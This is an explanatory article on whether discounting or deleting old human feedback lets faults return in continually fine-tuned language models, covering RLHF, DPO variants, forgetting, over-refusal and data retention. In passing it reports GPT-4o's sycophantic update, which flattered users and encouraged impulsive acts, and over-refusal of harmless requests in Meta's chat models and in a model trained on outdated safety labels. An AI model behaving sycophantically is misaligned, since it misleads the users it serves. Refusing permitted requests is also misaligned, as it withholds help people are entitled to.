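# Does dropping old human feedback erode the alignment of a continually updated model?

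## How models are updated on human feedback, and what it means to drop some of it

Developers regularly train new versions of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, after their release. Much of the training data is human feedback: ratings, corrections, comparisons of two answers, and signals inferred from what users do. As this feedback accumulates, developers seldom treat all of it alike. They may give newer judgements more weight than older ones, train only on the last few batches, or delete records because a user asked them to. Some of the old feedback, though, trained the model out of harmful behaviour. Whether that behaviour returns once the feedback is gone depends largely on what else still prevents it.

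Researchers call this repeated updating continual fine-tuning. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents it as normal practice in industry, where developers keep revising the preference data, test prompts, safety policies and scoring models, and rarely run the training procedure just once.

### From a flag to a new version

In an invented example, a woman taking warfarin, a blood thinner, has missed a dose and asks a chatbot whether to take a double dose today. The chatbot says yes, which is dangerous because too much warfarin can cause serious bleeding. She has read the leaflet, so she spots the mistake and flags the answer.

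Flagging a response does not immediately change the model. The model's behaviour comes from its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, and praise or blame in a chat does not change them, as Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains. The flag can affect the model only if a later training run uses it.

Turning feedback into training data takes human work. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta did this across 15 versions of a social chat model for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Software filters the logged conversations for privacy and safety and draws a varied sample. Annotators then rank alternative answers to the same message, or rewrite a bad one. In a process like this, the warfarin flag could become a preference pair: one answer that says to double the dose, one that says to skip the missed tablet and ring a pharmacist, and a label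 marking the second as better.

The pair can enter training at several points. The usual first stage is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce good answers word by word. If an annotator rewrote the warfarin answer, the rewrite can be one of those good answers. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, says this stage mostly teaches format and basic instruction-following, and that the model learns subtler human preferences later.

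Human preferences often enter training through a reward model, a second model that scores answers. For each pair of answers, its training minimises −log σ(*r*(preferred) − *r*(rejected)), where *r* is the score and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the two warfarin answers score the same, σ gives 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If the safe answer scores three points higher, σ gives 0.95 and the loss falls to 0.05. The chatbot, called the policy, then writes answers to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and training adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the policy from moving too far from a reference version. This process is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

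Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model, making the preferred answer in each pair more likely relative to the rejected one. Nie and colleagues used it as a small patch for urgent safety and style fixes. Such a patch might include a warfarin pair.

### Where old feedback can survive

The woman's flag may have left a trace in four places by the time the new version ships. The obvious one is the database, which holds the pair, so the developer can train on it again.

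The reward model can also retain old feedback. If a preference pair taught it that doubling a warfarin dose is bad, its weights keep that judgement after the pair is deleted from the database, until someone retrains the reward model without it. Developers can also use different data for the reward model and the policy. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta trained the reward model on all the preference data available at each round but used only the latest batches for DPO. Under that setup, an old warfarin pair would have dropped out of DPO but still influenced the reward model's scores.

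We can measure how well a reward model retains old judgements by testing it on old pairs. Nie and colleagues trained a series of reward models, each on all the batches to date. On one set of pairs from September 2024, that month's model agreed with the annotators 72.5% of the time. The December model, trained on three more batches, agreed 74.2% of the time. Adding new data therefore did not reduce agreement on these pairs, but the September pairs were still in the training data, so we cannot infer from this comparison what removing them would have done.

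Training on the pair also changed the policy's own weights. Dropping the pair does not undo that change, but nothing protects it from later training either. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) points out that "safety weights" are not separate from "capability weights", so later training adjusts the same weights that produce the model's refusals and cautions.

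The last place is the answers an older model wrote, which developers often use to train a new one. In rejection sampling, the older model produces several answers to each prompt, and a filter or a reward model selects the good ones as training examples. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026), a report on a model for agents in the physical world, describes an example. Its developers first used reinforcement learning to improve the model's reasoning. They then sampled four answers to each question from the improved model, filtered them down to about a million examples, and trained a new model from the clean pre-training checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights). The new model learned the improved model's reasoning only from its written answers. *Llama 2* (2023) describes a similar use of answers from earlier versions.

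Reasoning skill transferred in the Hy-Embodied case, and it seems reasonable to guess that caution does too. However, a policy that has learned the warfarin lesson will pass it on only if the prompts include questions about missed doses, or something close to them.

### Continuing from the last version, or starting again

Which of these places matter depends on where the next round of training begins. Some developers continue from the last checkpoint, and Cursor, which makes a coding tool, is an extreme case. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes a loop that collects users' reactions to the current model, turns them into rewards, adjusts all the weights and can ship a new checkpoint about every five hours. The team wants the data to be on-policy or nearly so, meaning that the model being trained is the one that produced the answers. If such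 a loop uses only fresh reactions, last month's feedback affects the model only through its earlier effect on the weights.

Others restart training from an earlier model. OpenAI's account of its ChatGPT updates, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes post-training as taking a pre-trained base model, fine-tuning it on a broad set of good answers and then running reinforcement learning. Meta's social chat models likewise began from a Llama 3.1 checkpoint. Restarting discards whatever the previous policy had learned in its weights, so the warfarin lesson has to be taught again through the stored pair, the reward model or answers sampled from an earlier policy.

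A little algebra makes the difference plain. Zhang, Gui and colleagues (2024), in *COPR*, study what they call continual alignment, in which each policy begins from the one before. The ideal result of a round, in their set-up, is

π*ₜ*(answer) ∝ π*ₜ₋₁*(answer) × exp(*rₜ*(answer) / β)

The new probability of an answer is proportional to its old probability multiplied by a factor that grows with its reward. A larger β keeps the new policy closer to the old one. Suppose β is 1 and the base model is equally likely to say "double it" and "skip it", ignoring all other answers. The first round of feedback gives "skip it" a reward three points higher, which multiplies its odds by about 20 and lowers the probability of the dangerous answer, "double it", from 50% to just under 5%. The second round contains no feedback about medicines, so the two answers earn equal rewards. The probability of "double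 it" then stays just under 5% if the developer continues from the last checkpoint, but returns to 50% if the developer restarts from the base model without the old pair and the earlier feedback has no other way to influence the new model.

In theory, continuing to train from the same weights preserves a lesson indefinitely after its feedback is dropped. In real networks the guarantee is weaker, because training on one kind of question also changes the answers to others. Even so, if someone wants the influence of a piece of feedback gone, deleting the record and continuing from the same weights may not remove it.

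Repeated full retraining is expensive, which gives developers a reason to keep updating an existing model instead. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) describes training a new reward model and a new policy at fixed intervals, each time from the original starting point and on all the data so far. Shorter intervals give better results, but each one requires another full round of training. The paper instead proposes updating both models step by step.

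### Four ways of losing feedback

"Dropping" feedback can mean quite different things. If we think of training as minimising a weighted sum, with one term for each example, we can distinguish these meanings by what happens to the weight on the warfarin pair.

Deletion removes the pair from use. A developer may delete it because a user asked, because it reached a set expiry date, or because the rules for labelling it changed. A fixed window sets the pair's weight to zero once it reaches a certain age, such as six months, although the record may remain in storage. A gradual discount shrinks the weight over time. If each month multiplies it by 0.8, a year-old pair counts about 7% as much as a new one. The window and the discount are both forms of recency weighting, and a developer can reverse either by changing a setting, as long as the records still exist.

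Dilution can happen without any decision about old feedback. If a dataset of 10,000 pairs includes 1,000 medical ones, they make up a tenth of the data. Adding 90,000 pairs about other things cuts their share to a hundredth, even though none are removed. A reward signal can also be diluted when another is added, and OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o is a clear example. The update made the model markedly sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive acts. Among other changes, OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company's early assessment, made within days of the event, was that the changes together, rather than the ratings alone, had weakened the primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

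Any of the four may affect only some of the places where feedback survives. Limiting DPO data to the last six months does not change an older reward model. Deleting a preference pair from every database does not change answers that an earlier policy already generated. To interpret a claim that a developer "dropped" old feedback, a reader needs to know where it was dropped from and whether the next round of training started from the last checkpoint or from the base model.

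### Forgetting, and the alignment tax

Evidence that neural networks can forget earlier training predates language models. In 1989, Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a small network on 17 sums involving the number one, such as 1 + 1 and 9 + 1, until it got them all right, then trained it on 17 sums involving two. After a single pass through the new sums, the network could no longer answer the old ones correctly. Its answers to 1 + 2 and 2 + 1 also got worse, even though those sums appeared in both sets.

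In a second experiment, McCloskey and Cohen trained the network on a list that paired items A with B, then on a list that paired A with C. After the same amount of practice on the second list, human subjects could still recall half of the first, but the network could recall almost none of it. The network learned both lists without trouble when trained on them at once, so the forgetting came from the order of training.

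Catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier learned behaviour when a network trains on something new, has been a problem in the field ever since. It happens because the network stores different lessons in overlapping sets of weights. In the warfarin case, a month of feedback about computer code could in principle nudge the model back towards bad advice on medicines. It is unclear how far the 1989 result carries over to modern language models. McRae and Hetherington found in 1993 that training a network on a broad sample of material beforehand reduced the interference, and modern language models have had an enormous amount of such training. The early experiments establish the mechanism but don't measure how large the effect would be in a chatbot.

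Training on human feedback can also make a model forget other things. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023) treats the alignment tax, the loss of other abilities when a model is trained to behave as people want, as a kind of forgetting that happens during RLHF. For example, the seventh version of Meta's social chat model, which was tuned on human feedback for engaging conversation, scored 50.5% on a hard mathematics test, against 68.0% for Llama 3 70B. Dropping old feedback raises the opposite concern, that the model will lose what it learned from that feedback.

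### What counts as erosion

A model's answers can change without getting worse. *Beyond Static Models* (2026), a survey of continual learning, stresses that the target of alignment moves, because views of desirable behaviour change and are contested. If medical guidance on missed doses changed, the chatbot's advice ought to change too. Erosion here means a safety regression, in which a later version behaves less safely than an earlier one on the same test, by a standard the developer still holds.

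Erosion can show up as a higher attack success rate, which is the share of harmful test requests with which the model complies, or as the return of a specific fault that feedback had corrected. Researchers need to look for both, since measuring the attack success rate can easily miss a returning fault. The warfarin question, for example, is an ordinary question with a harmful answer, so a test made up of requests for bomb recipes would never catch that fault. The GPT-4o episode was a failure of this sort. The offline evaluations generally looked good, but none of OpenAI's pre-release tests tracked sycophancy.

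Neither measure means much without the over-refusal rate, which is the share of harmless test requests that the model refuses. A model that refuses everything would have an attack success rate of zero and pass the warfarin test, but it would also refuse harmless questions about medicines. The over-refusal rate can change a lot between versions. On Meta's internal test conversations, false refusals rose above 30% in the fifth and sixth versions of the social chat model and settled at around 20% by the fifteenth.

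The over-refusal rate can help explain a rise in the attack success rate after an update. If over-refusal fell, the model may have become more willing to answer everything, a shift in its general threshold for refusing that might even be partly deliberate. If over-refusal stayed the same, the model has become worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, which looks much more like it has forgotten something it learned from feedback.

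### The ideal test

The cleanest test of whether dropping old feedback causes erosion would start with two identical copies of a model that has already learned from that feedback. Both would then train for several rounds on the same new data with the same settings. The researchers would keep the old feedback in one copy's training mix and remove it from the other's stored examples and reward model, making sure that no answers sampled from an earlier policy bring it back. After each round, they would measure the attack success rate, the over-refusal rate and a list of specific corrected faults. Zhang and colleagues summarize this kind of record by subtracting a model's current score on an old task from the best score it ever reached on that task.

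The usefulness of the result would depend on several details. The copy without the old feedback has fewer training examples, so the researchers should replace the removed ones with neutral material. Otherwise the two copies will differ in the amount of training as well as its content. They should repeat the experiment with different random seeds, since two training runs can differ by chance. They should run it once continuing from the last checkpoint and once restarting from the base model, because the algebra above predicts very different outcomes. They should also run more than one round, because a lesson that survives in the weights might fade too slowly for the first round to show any change.

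In real use, a model that starts giving bad advice again will attract new complaints, and those complaints may repair it. The test deliberately excludes this repair by holding the new data fixed, so it measures what the old feedback was contributing, not how a live service would fare.

A more common design compares a model before and after fine-tuning on data with no safety examples. It can show that safety got worse, but without a second model that kept its old feedback, it cannot show how much of the damage keeping that feedback would have prevented. Nie and colleagues came closer to the comparison needed in one experiment. They trained two models from the same checkpoint, one on prompts from the latest version's traffic and the other on prompts from earlier versions, and tested both on real users. The model trained on recent prompts had 10.6% more depth of engagement and 1.6% more breadth.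 However, the experiment compared old prompts with new ones, and the reported result measures engagement, not whether old faults returned.

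## Reasons for discounting or deleting old feedback

In Meta's experiment, recent prompts produced a more engaging chat model than older ones did. Developers have other reasons to favour new feedback. People change their minds, models improve beyond the answers that annotators once corrected, companies rewrite their safety rules, and privacy law limits how long they may keep personal data.

### Changing preferences

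Standard DPO gives every preference pair the same weight. Suppose users of a chatbot once liked long, thorough answers and now prefer short ones. If 80 batches of feedback date from before the change and 20 from after it, four fifths of the labels favour long answers, so the model will learn to write them.

Discarding the old labels removes this bias but leaves fewer data, so whatever the developer estimates from the remaining labels is noisier. Imagine a developer who wants to know what share of users prefer short answers. Each batch contains 100 labels, the true share is somewhere near 50%, and it rises by half a percentage point per batch. The developer can average the latest batch alone or include older ones:

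| Batches averaged | Lag behind the current share (points) | Sampling error (points) | Combined error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 6 | 1.25 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| 20 | 4.75 | 1.1 | 4.9 |
| 50 | 12.25 | 0.7 | 12.3 |

The best window here is six batches. If preferences changed a tenth as fast, it would be about 27 batches, and if they didn't change at all, keeping all the feedback would be best. How much old feedback to drop therefore depends on how fast preferences change, which developers usually don't know.

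The same trade-off shows up in real training. *Can Prompt Difficulty be Online Predicted for Accelerating RL Finetuning* (2025) describes a method that uses a model's past attempts to estimate how hard each training problem is for it. The model keeps improving, so old attempts make problems look harder than they now are. On a number puzzle called Countdown, results got worse when the researchers stopped discounting old attempts, but also when they used only the latest attempts, because the estimates became unstable. On a mathematics task where training was steadier, they switched the discount off. The feedback here was the model's own success or failure, not human judgement, but the statistics are much the same.

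People sometimes answer the same moral question differently within two weeks. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, showed just over 400 people pairs of imaginary kidney patients and asked which patient should get the only kidney. Each person completed three to five sessions over up to two weeks, with six pairs repeated in every session. On average, people changed their answer to a repeated pair 6–20% of the time, depending on the pair. Their answers were steadiest when nearly all the considerations favoured the same patient. For the least consistent participants, a model trained on one session's choices usually got worse at predicting their choices as time passed.

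Some of this instability may be noise, which would be a reason to keep old answers rather than discount them. If a participant thought the question over and changed her mind, her later answer should count for more, but if she was just tired on one of the two days, her earlier answer may be as good as the later one, and discounting it wastes useful data. Keswani and colleagues found patterns that fit both explanations, but they could not tell from people's choices alone which one applied to whom, and knowing the date of each answer does not settle this either.

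### Building a discount into DPO

The most developed proposal for handling drift in preference data is non-stationary DPO, which Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML. Ordinary DPO rests on the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability that people prefer answer *a* to answer *b* depends on the difference between the two answers' rewards. The non-stationary version lets the rewards change over time:

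P(*a* preferred to *b* at time *t*) = σ(*r*(*a*, *t*) − *r*(*b*, *t*))

At time 10 a long answer might have the higher reward, and at time 90 the short one. The developer wants a policy that suits the present, time *T*, but has only labels from earlier times. The method treats every old label as evidence about present rewards and gives it less weight the older it is. For each pair *i*, collected at time *tᵢ*, let *hᵢ* measure how far the policy has shifted towards the preferred answer and away from the rejected one, compared with a fixed reference model:

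*hᵢ* = τ log[π(preferred) / π_ref(preferred)] − τ log[π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected)]

Here π is the policy's probability for an answer, π_ref is the reference model's, and τ controls how closely the policy stays to the reference. Training then minimises

loss = −Σᵢ γ^(*T* − *tᵢ* − 1) × log σ(*hᵢ*)

The discount is gradual. The newest pairs, from time *T* − 1, get full weight, and each step further back multiplies a pair's weight by γ, a number between 0 and 1. As γ approaches 1, the loss approaches that of ordinary DPO. The rest of the training procedure can stay the same, which is a large part of the method's appeal.

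To prove results about this method, Son and colleagues have to limit how much preferences can change. They describe the ideal policy at each time step by a list of *d* numbers and assume that the distances between successive lists add up to at most a known limit, *B*. The change can come in one jump or in many small steps. The proof also assumes a simple class of policies, in which the log-odds between two answers are a weighted sum of fixed features. It requires some data from every time step and a reference model that gives enough probability to a wide range of answers.

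The result concerns regret, the gap in average reward between the trained policy and the best policy for present preferences. Part of the error behind this gap comes from having limited, noisy data, and part comes from drift. To balance the two, Son and colleagues set

γ = 1 − √(*B* / (*dT*))

With that choice, and ignoring logarithmic factors, the bound on regret is proportional to *d* × √*B* / *n*^(1/4), where *n* is the number of pairs. More drift means a smaller γ and a looser bound. More data tightens the bound slowly. Halving it takes 16 times as many pairs, compared with four times for standard methods for unchanging rewards.

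Regret is an average over prompts, computed with present rewards. A policy could have very low regret and still give a dangerous answer to a question that one user in a million asks. The theorem supports discounting as a way to match current preferences on average, but it doesn't guarantee that the policy will keep any specific old correction.

### The tests with and without drift

Son and colleagues first tried the method on an artificial problem with 100 time steps and 20 pairs per step. Preferences stayed fixed for the first third, rotated gradually to a new position during the second, and stayed there for the last. Ordinary DPO did worst. The discounted version predicted over 80% of the test preferences correctly for any γ between 0.5 and 0.97. The formula above gives about 0.94 for this problem, which is inside that range. A fixed window did about as well when it covered exactly the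 last 33 steps. A longer window included conflicting labels, which reduced accuracy, and a ten-step window slowed training.

They then fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, a small language model, on data with simulated drift. One dataset used survey answers and moved gradually from American opinions to German, Japanese or Brazilian ones. Discounted DPO predicted over 60% of the final preferences correctly, compared with about 55% for ordinary DPO. In another dataset, one reward model labelled the early pairs and a different one labelled the late pairs. When the switch came late and reversed most of the labels, discounting improved accuracy by up to 20%. With a switch at step 81, 80 of the 100 steps carry the old labels, so equal weighting favours the old preferences. With γ = 0.95, the last 20 steps get about 64% of the total weight, so the new preferences outweigh the old ones.

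They also ran a test with no drift, and the two methods performed equally well. This is a strong point in favour of discounting, since a developer who isn't sure whether preferences are drifting could apply a discount as a precaution. However, the researchers had assigned pairs to time steps at random, so the most recent steps contained the same mixture of topics as the oldest, and recent pairs could probably teach a model whatever the discounted pairs could. Real feedback would lack this overlap if people stopped sending corrections about a fault once the developer had fixed it.

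In another of their datasets, the early labels came from a reward for helpfulness and the later ones from a reward for safety, and the two often disagreed. When the change was gradual, discounting the old labels improved accuracy by over 10%. It was also good for safety, because the old labels were the less safe ones. But the method discounts labels by date alone, so if the safety labels had come first, it would have suppressed them.

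### What happens to an old correction

Son and colleagues used γ = 0.95 in several of their language-model tests. If we apply that discount once per batch, a pair loses half its weight in about 13.5 batches, and the combined weight of all stored batches never exceeds that of 1 / (1 − 0.95) = 20 new ones. A correction that is 90 batches old has about 1% of its original weight, so a hundred warfarin pairs from that batch would count about as much as one new pair.

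The time this takes depends on how often batches arrive. Ninety batches take about 21 months if they arrive weekly, but less than 19 days at the pace of Cursor's five-hour loop.

A pair with a weight of 1% still pushes the model in the right direction if no other pair contradicts it. But the push is a hundred times weaker than before, and training stops after a limited number of steps. In the artificial problem, the policy needed more steps to reach the same accuracy when γ was smaller.

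Giving older feedback less weight makes sense for preferences that change, such as how long answers should be. But doubling a dose of warfarin is as dangerous now as it was 90 batches ago. A single discount rate reduces the weight of both kinds of feedback equally, because it depends only on the age of each preference pair.

An obvious answer is to use separate discounts, such as 0.95 for matters of taste and 1 for prohibitions, so that prohibitions never lose weight. The kidney study gives this some support, since people's answers were most stable where the considerations most clearly favoured one answer. Judgements about plainly dangerous advice seem likely to be fairly stable too, though the study did not test that.

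Separate discounts require someone to sort the pairs, and many pairs belong in both groups. For example, an annotator may have preferred an answer because it was both safer and shorter. The undiscounted group also keeps growing in relative weight. Suppose each batch has 1,000 pairs, ten of them about prohibitions. Those pairs start at 1% of the total weight and reach about 5% after 100 batches and about a third after 1,000. Without a cap, the model might become far too ready to refuse. Some rules that look permanent also change, as medical guidance sometimes does. I expect separate discounts to work well for a short list of clear prohibitions and less well for the many corrections that nobody thought to mark as permanent.

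Software could help sort outdated feedback from feedback that still applies. In *PEARL*, Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy (2026) note that a person who switches from wanting short answers to wanting detailed ones still wants them to be accurate. Their system chooses which of several language models' answers to show each user, based on a small network that predicts the user's rating. It also tracks how much evidence it has about each feature of the answers. When a rating is surprisingly far from the prediction, the system lowers its confidence only in the features involved and tries alternatives there. In tests with 1,500 users and simulated changes of preference, this beat fixed windows and uniform discounts by 3 to 10 points.

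The result supports selective forgetting, but the method alone would not protect an old correction. Although the system preserves its confidence in features that still predict well, it periodically retrains the prediction network on recent observations. It also leaves the language models unchanged, so the experiment tests choosing between answers rather than training a model to write them.

### When the model has outgrown its feedback

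Old feedback can mislead even if nobody's preferences have changed. A preference pair only records that one answer was better than another. If both came from a much weaker model, the current model may already write something better than either. For the warfarin question, the old preferred answer might be a curt instruction to skip the tablet, while the new model also asks when the dose was due and explains which signs of bleeding to watch for. Training towards the old answer could make the model worse. Some developers insist on using on-policy data because of the same concern.

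Dhaipule, Kharbanda and colleagues (2026), in *StalePO*, studied this problem in machine translation at Amazon. The company wanted to improve a new, stronger model using translators' corrections of an older system's output. The corrections tended to stay close to the old system's wording, with 55% nearer to its output and only 24% nearer to the new model's. The corrected translations were usually worse than the new model's own, but they were better in a few respects, such as following the company's style guide.

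Ordinary DPO handles such pairs badly because it only widens the gap between the preferred and rejected answers, which it can do by making the preferred answer more likely even when that answer is worse than the model's own. StalePO instead tends to make both old answers less likely, the rejected one more so, which teaches the model what to avoid without training it to copy the correction. It also penalizes the model for becoming less likely to produce its own original answer. Finally, it limits how far the model's predictions can move at each word or part of a word, so that fixing a small style fault disturbs less of the sentence.

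The researchers tested this on a model with 120 billion parameters. For English to Hindi, they selected about 24,000 old corrections that mostly concerned style and punctuation. StalePO raised the share of translations that passed all seven quality checks by 14.9 percentage points according to an automated judge, and by 13.8 points according to professional translators. Ordinary DPO lowered the automated figure by 0.4 points, and directly imitating the corrections raised it by 1.8. For English to Turkish, where the researchers did not select the corrections, StalePO raised the share by 4.6 points.

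The starting model in this comparison shows what would have happened if Amazon had discarded the old corrections. Using them with ordinary DPO was no better than discarding them, but using them with a method designed for stale data was considerably better. The Hindi model's improvement in style did come with a drop in accuracy, of 5.4 points on the automated check and 3.5 on the human one. Dhaipule and colleagues also note that the method gives no benefit once the new model is better in every respect. Discarding the feedback would then sacrifice no improvement, although keeping it might still help prevent the model from getting worse later, which the study did not test.

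### When the safety rules change

Developers also revise what they want a model to refuse. A label that was correct under last year's rules may be wrong under this year's, and training on both years' labels gives the model contradictory signals. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) described this problem in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, for a chatbot that OpenAI periodically fine-tunes to match an updated specification. They pointed out that collecting or relabelling human data each time is slow and expensive.

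A small number of safety labels can have a large effect, so outdated ones can matter even when they are few. In one study's main comparison, human safety labels made up only about 1% of the reward model's data. According to human evaluators, adding them cut the share of answers with unsafe content from about 6% to zero, but raised refusals of harmless requests from about 2% to 15%. The researchers also trained a model on outdated safety labels, and it refused too many harmless requests.

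Deleting such labels is the simplest remedy, but it also removes the ones that are still correct. Relabelling keeps the prompts and answers and changes only the judgement. Sometimes a small repair to the data is enough. The first model that Mu and colleagues trained on their human safety data refused every harmless request in the evaluation. They traced this to the comparisons for harmless prompts, only a third of which included a refusal marked as a bad answer. After they replaced one flawed answer with a refusal in the comparisons for every harmless prompt and retrained, the model no longer refused everything.

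For the longer term, they proposed storing the rules instead of relying on the labels. They broke the safety policy into simple statements, such as "the answer contains a short apology" or "the answer judges the user". A language model checks whether each statement is true, and a small formula turns the results into a reward. When the policy changes, researchers can edit the rules and refit the formula in a few minutes on a laptop. The approach needed 518 hand-labelled answers. When the team added this reward to that of a reward model trained on outdated labels, the resulting model became safer and its over-refusals fell by 10%. Developers can sometimes leave old labels in place and correct for them with a newer signal.

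*Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (2026) describes a method that stores the attributes of each prompt and answer, along with the rules that turn them into a preference label. Anyone can then recompute the label without running a language model again. If a rule changes, a developer could in principle update every affected label at once, provided the new rule uses only recorded attributes. Otherwise, someone would have to review each answer again.

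All of these repairs require the developer to have kept the prompts and answers. Privacy rules sometimes prevent that.

### Retention limits and deletion requests

Under Article 5 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company may keep personal data in a form that identifies people only for as long as its purpose requires. The article gives no number of years, so companies set their own limits and must be able to justify them. Article 17 gives people a right to have their data erased in certain circumstances, for example when the company no longer needs the data, or when they withdraw their consent and the company has no other legal basis for using it. This right has exceptions, including for legal claims. Neither article applies to truly anonymous data.

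According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, when a user of its consumer products presses the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, the company stores the whole conversation for up to five years. It removes the link to the user's ID before using the feedback, and may train models on it. Anthropic applies the same five-year limit to feedback on its business products. An earlier, undated Anthropic help page listed the limit as ten years.

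Examples of misuse can expire sooner. According to *How long do you store my data?*, Anthropic keeps conversations for up to two years if its automated systems flag them as breaking its usage policy, and keeps the accompanying safety scores for up to seven. It may keep conversations longer if the law requires it or if it needs them to combat violations.

The retention section of OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026) gives no fixed period for keeping feedback. When users delete a conversation, OpenAI removes it from its systems within 30 days, with exceptions for security and legal reasons and for data it has already de-identified and separated from the account of a user who allowed training. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* says that rating an answer allows the company to train on the entire conversation, even if the user has otherwise opted out of training.

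For most feedback, a five-year limit matters less than the developer's discount rate. With weekly batches and γ = 0.95, a five-year-old pair has less than two millionths of its original weight, so it would have stopped having any practical effect long before the developer had to delete it. The limit matters more to a developer who trains on all past feedback equally or keeps old safety corrections at full weight.

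Deleting a record does not change a model that has already learned from it. Anthropic, for example, says it leaves deleted chats out of future training, but they remain part of training runs already in progress and of models it has already trained. To remove a record's influence, the developer has to retrain without it or deliberately alter the weights. Whether data protection law requires the developer to do so depends partly on whether anyone could extract personal data from the model.

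A developer can also honor a deletion request and keep the part of the lesson that isn't personal. For example, it can erase the woman's conversation about her warfarin and write a synthetic pair showing that people should not take a double dose to make up for a missed one.

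## Why recent feedback stops mentioning a mistake once it has been corrected

A developer who trains only on recent feedback relies on users to report the model's faults. This works for faults the model still has, but not well for those that earlier feedback removed, because users don't complain about a mistake the model has stopped making.

The argument has five steps:

1. Users report a fault, and training on their reports makes it rare.
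2. Because the fault is rare, few new reports of it arrive.
3. The old reports leave the training data, whether through a fixed window, a discount or deletion.
4. Nothing else in training discourages the fault.
5. Later training on other subjects changes the model's weights, and the fault comes back.

The first three steps are mostly record-keeping, and some safety training already includes the third. *Self-ReSET* (2026) describes a method that saves the points at which a model's reasoning turns unsafe and trains the model to recover from them. When the store is full, it discards the oldest examples so that the rest stay close to the current model's mistakes. The fourth and fifth steps are claims about how training works in practice, and the argument could fail at either.

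### How fast the reports disappear

Suppose a chatbot has a million conversations a week, one in 1,000 contains a particular fault, and users flag 1% of the faulty answers. That makes 1,000 faulty answers and ten flags a week, so a four-week window holds 40 flags. The developer trains on them, and the fault becomes a hundred times rarer. The chatbot now gives ten faulty answers a week, and users flag one about every ten weeks.

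The old flags leave the window over the next month. About 30 remain after one week, 20 after two and 10 after three. From the fourth week on, the window holds 0.4 flags on average. If users flag independently of one another, the chance that it holds none is e^(−0.4), so about 67% of the time the developer is training on feedback that doesn't mention the fault.

Suppose the fault starts to return. Users flag one in 100 faulty answers on average, so if the developer needs ten flags to notice a pattern, about 1,000 people will get a faulty answer first.

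The 1% is invented, but it is not far from measured rates. In *Reading Between the Lines* (2025), 372 users of a chat tool for programmers pressed the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button on about 0.6% of turns. *DRIFT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) puts the share of users willing to give explicit feedback at 1–3%. These figures cover all answers, good and bad. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) notes that people may be more likely to rate an answer from Anthropic's Claude when it is notably helpful or notably poor, so 1% could be too low for an obvious fault. It is probably too high for a hidden one. The woman who asked about warfarin flagged the answer because she had read the leaflet, and someone who hadn't read it might have pressed thumbs-up.

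Developers can also look for complaints inside the conversation. Wang and colleagues used about 89,000 real ChatGPT conversations, 12% of which had been automatically labelled as having a dissatisfied user. If 30% of faulty answers drew a complaint that the developer in the example could detect, the window would still hold 12 reports after the correction.

A service with a hundred times the traffic would have 40 flags in the window after the correction. But it would also have a hundred times as much feedback about everything else, so the correction would still cut the fault's share of the data a hundredfold. Staff could still find the fault if they looked for it, but ordinary training would give it very little weight.

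### Good answers as evidence

After the correction, people still ask about missed doses, and the chatbot now answers them well. If the developer trains on those answers and on users' or annotators' approval of them, each one could reinforce the correction. Step four would then be false, and the developer wouldn't need the old flags.

Whether recent feedback still covers a corrected mistake depends on how often the relevant prompts arrive. Suppose the developer trains on a random 10,000 of the million weekly conversations. Of that million, 100,000 are about medicines, and 1% of those used to contain a dangerous answer. The sample then includes about 1,000 conversations about medicines every week, and after the correction nearly all of them contain good answers. Although the fault was rare, the prompts are common, so the model keeps training on good answers to them.

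By contrast, ten people a week ask about an unusual combination of drugs, and the chatbot used to get this question wrong every time. The sample includes the question about once in ten weeks, so a four-week window has a 67% chance of containing no example of it, however well the chatbot now answers. The developer probably learned of the fault from a specialist tester, since users would have flagged it only about once every ten weeks even before the correction. The argument applies mainly to faults like this one, on rare prompts.

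The model can also lose a correction on common prompts, because some training methods teach it little from good answers alone. It can learn from them through supervised fine-tuning, but a preference pair also needs a worse answer. If both of the model's answers about warfarin say to skip the missed tablet, the annotator will choose between them for some other reason, such as length.

Wang and colleagues describe this as a general weakness of methods in which a model generates both answers in a pair. As the model improves, the two answers become more alike and the training signal fades. Their method keeps real answers that users were dissatisfied with as the rejected answers, and has the current model write new preferred answers in every round. A 7-billion-parameter model trained this way improved until the fourth round and slipped slightly in the fifth, while two rival methods peaked in the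 first round and then declined. *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) also restores the contrast, by using rejected answers from an older version of the model. Both studies suggest that old bad answers contain information that recent good ones lack, but they measured general quality and did not check whether old faults returned.

Reinforcement learning can have the same weakness. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common method for language models, the model writes several answers to each prompt, and training compares each answer's reward with the group's average:

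advantage of an answer = its reward − average reward of the group

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If all eight answers in a group are correct, every advantage is zero and the prompt has no effect on the model. *MCPO* (2026) notes that nothing in the training objective then preserves the model's behaviour on that prompt, and that some developers filter out such prompts to save computation.

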